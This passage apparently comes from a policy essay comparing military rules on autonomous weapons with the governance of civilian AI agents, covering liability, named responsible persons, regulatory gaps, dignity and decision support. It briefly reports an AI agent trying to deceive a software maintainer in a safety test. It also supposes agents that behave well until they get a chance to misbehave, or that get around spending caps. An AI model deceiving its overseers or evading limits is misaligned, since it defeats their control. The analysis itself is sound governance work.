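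But the directive covers individuals only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property and data used only for work, and it does not cover purely financial losses or breaches of privacy on their own. Much of the harm that office agents can do therefore falls outside it.

### Confidential files sent to the wrong client

Suppose a consultancy advises two competitors, Harcourt Foods and Harcourt Farms. On Friday, a consultant tells the firm's AI agent to send the latest cost files to "Harcourt", meaning Harcourt Foods. The agent sends the files, including a spreadsheet with the pay of 80 employees, to Harcourt Farms. The consultant finds out on Monday when the recipient calls.

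A software firm sold the agent to the consultancy and built it on another company's model. Four questions help to sort out the responsibility:

| Party | Could it foresee the harm? | Could it prevent it? | Could it stop it? | Would it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The general type of error, through tests | By training the model to ask when a name is ambiguous | No, it does not see the email | Probably not, unless a contract provides for it |
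| Software firm | Yes, from errors across many customers | By checking that the files belong to the recipient | Yes, by building in a delay before sending | Perhaps, up to a limit in its contract |
| Consultancy | Yes, it knew both clients' names | By giving the agent one client's folder at a time | Yes, if someone could cancel during a delay | Usually first |
| Consultant | Only if she knew that the agent guesses | By giving the full name | Only if she saw the recipient in time | Seldom, though she could face discipline |

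The software firm can learn about the problem fastest. If the agent picks the wrong recipient once in 2,000 emails, a consultancy that sends 40 a day would see one such mistake about every 50 working days and might blame a careless employee. With 500 customers of that size, the firm's agents would make about ten mistakes a day, but the firm can notice the pattern only if customers report the mistakes.

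The consultancy will usually pay first because it promised Harcourt Foods confidentiality. Blaming the agent would not help. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and made the airline compensate a customer the chatbot had misinformed about fares. The employees whose pay leaked could also claim compensation under EU data protection law from a company whose breach of that law harmed them. If the total loss is €200,000 and the software firm's contract limits its liability to a year's fees of €12,000, the consultancy could have to pay at least €188,000 itself.

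Who pays therefore depends more on the contracts than on who had control. This can be reasonable if the consultancy accepted the limit in return for a lower price and has insurance, but it gives the software firm less reason to fix a fault that mostly costs its customers money.

How blame should be shared depends on details that the table leaves out. Baum and colleagues distinguish failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection, each of which points to a different responsible party. In this case, the consultancy may never have specified that each client's files must be kept separate. If it did, the software firm may have translated the instruction into a setting that did not work. Or the agent may have had a clear, working instruction and failed to comply with it, which would be a reason to examine the model and the product around it. Or the logs may have recorded two similar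 mistakes in October that nobody at the consultancy inspected.

The consultant's responsibility depends on what the agent showed her. If it displayed the name Harcourt Farms and she had time to read it, she shares the blame. If this was her 300th confirmation of the day, or the screen showed only "Harcourt", disciplining her would make her a moral crumple zone, blamed for a failure she had little control over, and the next employee would face the same problem.

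### What a fair named-person rule needs

Naming one person who answers for the agent would help the consultancy avoid the confusion of the ferry case. The four questions also indicate that this person needs information to foresee harm, authority to prevent or stop it, and records to show afterwards whether she used that information and authority well.

She must have the authority to refuse to switch the agent on, to restrict its access to files, and to stop it without first asking the manager whose project would be delayed. A director who overrules her should have to do so in writing and answer for that decision.

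She needs to know what the agent can do as well as how often it fails. Nannini and colleagues advise providers to list all of an agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems, and everyone it affects. The consultancy needs such a list from the software firm, along with known errors and notice of any new model. It should ask for these in the contract, because Article 25 will not help with an ordinary office agent that is not high-risk.

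The records should show what the consultant asked for, which files and address the agent chose, what appeared on her screen, which version of the model was running and who had approved its access. They can expose the named person to blame, but they can also protect her by showing that she asked for a recipient check in September and the finance director refused to pay for it. The named person should not be the only one able to edit or delete them.

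The Senate's draft rules for autonomous weapons provide for all three elements, but the HALO Act could name a distant general as the person responsible. A company makes the same mistake when it names its chief executive for every agent, and the opposite mistake when it names a junior employee who knows exactly what the agent does but has no power to restrict it.

Even with all three elements, the named person should answer only for her own decisions. She should have to explain to Harcourt Foods what happened, and she may lose her job if she ignored a clear warning. Her company should still pay compensation, because it profits from the agent and can buy insurance. The software firm needs its own named person, since nobody at the consultancy can answer for a recipient check the software firm designed badly.

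## Where does the comparison between weapons and general-purpose AI break down?

The military practice of naming a responsible person suits a consultancy fairly well. Other military rules fit civilian AI much less well, and the officials who wrote them had no reason to design them for civilian use.

### What each regime leaves out

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) excludes cyberspace capabilities and systems that are not weapons. It therefore doesn't cover an AI agent that orders spare parts for the Army or one that breaks into an enemy's computer network, even if the break-in does as much damage as a missile.

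The AI Act excludes systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by a ministry or a private company (the text is reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*). According to an article on Verfassungsblog, a website about constitutional law, negotiators settled this wording in the final stages of their talks, and the limits of the exclusion are uncertain because national security is hard to distinguish from public security. The word "exclusively" also narrows the exclusion, so the Act can apply to an army's reconnaissance drone when a rescue service borrows it to search for flood victims.

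artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, a copy of the relevant part of the preamble, bases the exclusion on the EU treaties, which leave national security to the member states, and on the role of public international law. Kowalczewska concludes that it mainly reflects this division of powers and not a belief that military AI needs a separate ethics. The exclusions therefore don't show that the two fields have nothing to teach each other. But they do leave a gap. Planning software that a European army uses only for war is outside the AI Act because it is military, and a rule limited to autonomous weapons would not cover it either. The law of war still governs the attacks it helps to plan.

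### How the systems and their settings differ

Under the ethical principles in its directive, the U.S. Department of Defense should give each AI capability "explicit, well-defined uses" and test it within them. People who test a ship's defensive gun know roughly what it will face. Nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model, so the developer's tests are less informative and more of the testing is left to the deployer. For example, a hospital that uses the model only to summarise referral letters has defined a use that somebody can test.

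Even a well-defined military purpose may become unclear when the situation changes. Tan imagines a drone swarm launched against a formation of tanks that scouts detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the commander's approval still covers attacking them individually.

A strike can kill people and nobody can undo it, whereas much of an office agent's work is reading files, drafting text and changing entries that a colleague can change back. Companies can therefore supervise most of an agent's actions more lightly than armies supervise strikes. They also have many more outcomes to learn from. But small harms add up, and people can reverse them only after noticing them. If a benefits agency's software underpays 100,000 people by €10 a month, no single payment looks worth investigating, yet the claimants lose €12 million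 a year. Under a rule that requires review only of serious acts, nobody would have to check these payments.

The armed services must certify that operators have trained on a weapon's capabilities and the rules for using it. Discipline can also keep a weapon less autonomous than its software allows. Anduril's Altius drones can carry out a whole mission by themselves, but Tan cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive said an operator still makes the final decision to attack.

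Members of the public are not under military discipline, and many users of Anthropic's coding agent turned off its requests for approval when they could. A developer that sells to the public therefore has to build into its software many of the limits that an army can put in a manual.

Kowalczewska considers international humanitarian law more robust than civilian AI regulation because it deals with specific acts such as targeting. A single general-purpose model, by contrast, can raise questions of employment, medical, tax and consumer law in dozens of countries. No one reviewer could answer them all, which is another reason to review each use separately. But injured people have a better chance of enforcing civilian law. The SCHUFA dispute over a refused loan reached the EU's highest court, while an American court rejected claims by the victims' relatives after the Vincennes disaster.

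An army that restrains itself may lose an advantage to an enemy that does not. Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence*, reports that some states are unwilling to accept limits while their rivals remain free of them. In its June 2026 memorandum, the White House accused competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". By contrast, two insurers in the same country have the same regulator, which can require both to have a doctor review refusals to cover treatment.

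Civilian lawmakers can therefore ask for slower and more careful review than a navy could accept. They can also impose it more easily. Kowalczewska points out that the EU's rules bind companies that want to make money in its market, and that such rules are simpler to arrange than a multilateral arms treaty. This advantage is smaller for frontier AI, because no common regulator supervises how competing American and Chinese developers train their models.

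Military rivalry also encourages secrecy. Romansky explains that secrecy about AI makes it harder for governments to judge one another's capabilities. The White House memorandum calls for a classified annex and, as Nguyen and Horowitz note, places accountability in the military chain of command rather than with external regulators. Civilian regulators have much more freedom to publish. A public register of AI failures in hospitals would help other hospitals avoid them, but publishing a weapon's failures could help an enemy exploit them.

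The main weakness of the military lessons is that weapons and general-purpose AI go wrong in different ways. The directive mostly addresses failures and outside interference. A missile with a broken seeker may hit the wrong ship, but it does not look for another way to reach a goal. An AI agent may pursue something its user did not ask for, as one did when it tried to deceive a software maintainer in the UK AI Security Institute's July test.

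Engineers can measure how often a component fails and expect a similar rate in similar conditions, but an AI agent might behave well until it gains a new opportunity to misbehave. Armed forces have long faced a similar problem with people, so they vet staff, divide authority and require more than one person to act before a nuclear missile can launch. These precautions against untrustworthy insiders may be a better model than the rules on weapons for overseeing agents with wide access.

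### The dignity objection

Some people would object to autonomous weapons even if the weapons never made a mistake. The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes calls for regulation or a ban, many of which are motivated by ethical concerns, including human dignity. Christof Heyns, then a UN special rapporteur, argued in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council that machines should not have the power of life and death over people. On this view, whoever decides to kill must be able to recognise the victim as a human being and hold back. A weapon that matches a body to a target profile can't do this, so using it wrongs even a lawful, correctly identified target.

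Critics reply that other weapons have the same fault. An artillery crew that shells a distant trench does not consider the soldiers in it as individuals. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems, Killer Robots and Human Dignity* (2019), the robotics researcher Amanda Sharkey examined several versions of the dignity argument and advised campaigners not to rely on it alone. A supporter of the argument can answer that the crew could have refused to fire. A commander can also refuse to launch an autonomous weapon, but must decide before anyone knows whom it will attack.

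Criminal sentencing is probably the strongest civilian parallel. A sentence expresses blame as well as imposing a penalty, and a defendant may reasonably want it to come from a person who has listened and can assign blame. Since 1978, French law has barred courts from basing a judgment about someone's behaviour on an automated profile of their personality. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a computer-generated risk score but not to let it determine the sentence.

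The AI Act bans a few uses outright, including certain forms of social scoring. Improving a system's accuracy would not make these uses legal. Kowalczewska, who sees human dignity as a foundation of both civilian and military rules on AI, notes that European lawmakers did not explain in detail why these uses conflict with democratic values.

Others would say that dignity depends on how an institution treats people, whether a person or a machine makes the decision. If a disabled claimant waits four months for an official to spend three minutes on her file, the official's involvement shows her little respect. The institution may respect her more by paying her the correct amount the next day, giving reasons, and letting her appeal to a person. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), by Benjamin Chen and colleagues, reports experiments that give this view some support. People thought proceedings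 were less fair before an AI judge than before a human one, but the gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing or gave a decision they could understand. The experiments measured perceived fairness, though, and a procedure can seem fair while failing to respect someone.

The dignity objection is fairly persuasive for decisions that condemn a person, such as a criminal sentence or a finding of benefit fraud, but weak for routine calculations of what somebody is owed. Davidovic lists dignity among the purposes of human judgment, along with safety, assigning responsibility and institutional stability, and argues that the purpose affects where and how a person must be involved. An agency can check whether human review serves safety by measuring how many errors its reviewers catch. That test would not show whether review serves dignity, because a judge who copies a risk score without thinking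 has failed the defendant in this respect even when the score is right.

### Where the comparison is closest

Military decision-support software has most in common with civilian AI. It analyses information and recommends a target or a plan, which a person then approves or rejects. Wood and colleagues trace such systems to the 1970s, when they relied on elaborate decision trees, and note that medicine uses them too. A modern example, Palantir's MetaConstellation, combines satellite images, radar and social media posts. Palantir says users can question it in plain English. Davidovic compares this kind of work to fraud detection at a bank, which combines data on a customer's payments, devices and locations to assess risk.

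The two fields also increasingly share the same models. In its memorandum, the White House tells national security agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI and to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. Romansky adds that even if armed forces built their own AI, they would use the same techniques as civilian developers. In a January 2026 strategy quoted by Davidovic, the Pentagon promises to develop agents for uses "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it.

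Davidovic uses the example of a prosecutor to explain the problem with final approval. A police officer tells her that someone resembling a suspect was near the scene of a murder and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but leaves out video evidence of his alibi. She charges him in good faith. Her approval does little to explain the mistake, because the officer's choice of evidence had largely determined her decision.

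An agent that selects intelligence for a commander can have the same influence. It also divides the commander's instruction into smaller goals and reorders them as events develop, so it may reinterpret what the commander wanted. Davidovic concludes that final sign-off is then "little more than window-dressing".

She considers a ban on such agents unrealistic and instead recommends testing people and agents together, building some safeguards that no language model interprets, and limiting how far human judgment can be from the outcome. Her argument is conceptual, and she acknowledges that it is unclear how far armed forces have adopted these agents.

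A loan officer who reads only an agent's summary of an application has the same problem as the prosecutor. But the applicant, unlike a military target, can challenge the decision. If she receives the reasons for a refusal, she may notice that the agent missed her second job and send in the payslips. Civilian lawmakers should therefore value a right to see and contest the evidence at least as highly as another layer of approval. This right helps less if the applicant doesn't know that an agent was involved, or if she needs the money before anyone can hear her appeal.

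Military rules offer little settled guidance on decision support. Tan finds it unclear where planning agents would fall under the directive, even though AI automated or advised on steps before and after weapons were fired in the war on Iran. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. The Senate committee's draft would apply to military AI as well as autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association, but would also urge the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies.

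Armed forces may have more to learn from civilian law in this area. Romansky recommends that international talks on military AI borrow from the EU's AI Act, for example by turning broad principles into specific measures against particular risks. The White House wants its policy for AI in national security systems to be as consistent as appropriate with the rules for other federal systems.

### Which lessons carry over?

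| Military lesson | Verdict for civilian AI | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve approval for a few serious acts | Carries over | Reviewers lose attention in any job where the system is nearly always right |
| Limit duration, area and scale | Carries over | These limits reduce harm even if nobody understands the system |
| Repeat a review after major changes | Carries over | A new model or tool can make earlier tests irrelevant |
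| Give the responsible person power to refuse | Carries over | Without it, that person cannot prevent foreseeable harm |
| Have a person select each target | Needs changing | Agents take too many minor actions, so people should select the types of action that need approval |
| Limit the type of target | Needs changing | One tool can do harmless and harmful things, so the limits must also cover data and combinations of actions |
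| Let the state review its own weapons | Needs changing | A civilian regulator can be independent of the company and publish more |
| Hold the commander responsible | Needs changing | Several companies share control, and contracts take the place of ranks |
| Treat final approval as proof of human judgment | Misleads | The software may have selected the evidence |
| Rely on orders to keep use within limits | Misleads for public products | Customers are not under military discipline |
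| Approve a system because it has some lawful use | Misleads | Almost every general-purpose model has one |

Limits on duration, area and scale carry over best to general-purpose AI because they depend least on why a system goes wrong. A €500 spending cap in the bank's software works whether a company's purchasing agent has misread a price or is pursuing a goal nobody gave it. The cap fails if the agent can open another account, so the company still has to consider how the agent might get around it.

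Human approval is harder to transfer from weapons to general-purpose AI because its value depends on the approver's training, evidence and time. An organisation that copies only the approval step leaves these out.

Orders can still limit how people use general-purpose AI when the users are professionals. A hospital can tell its radiologists not to use an assistant on children's scans, check whether they comply and discipline those who do not. The developer of a health chatbot has no such authority over a parent at home, so it must design the chatbot to respond safely when the patient is a child.
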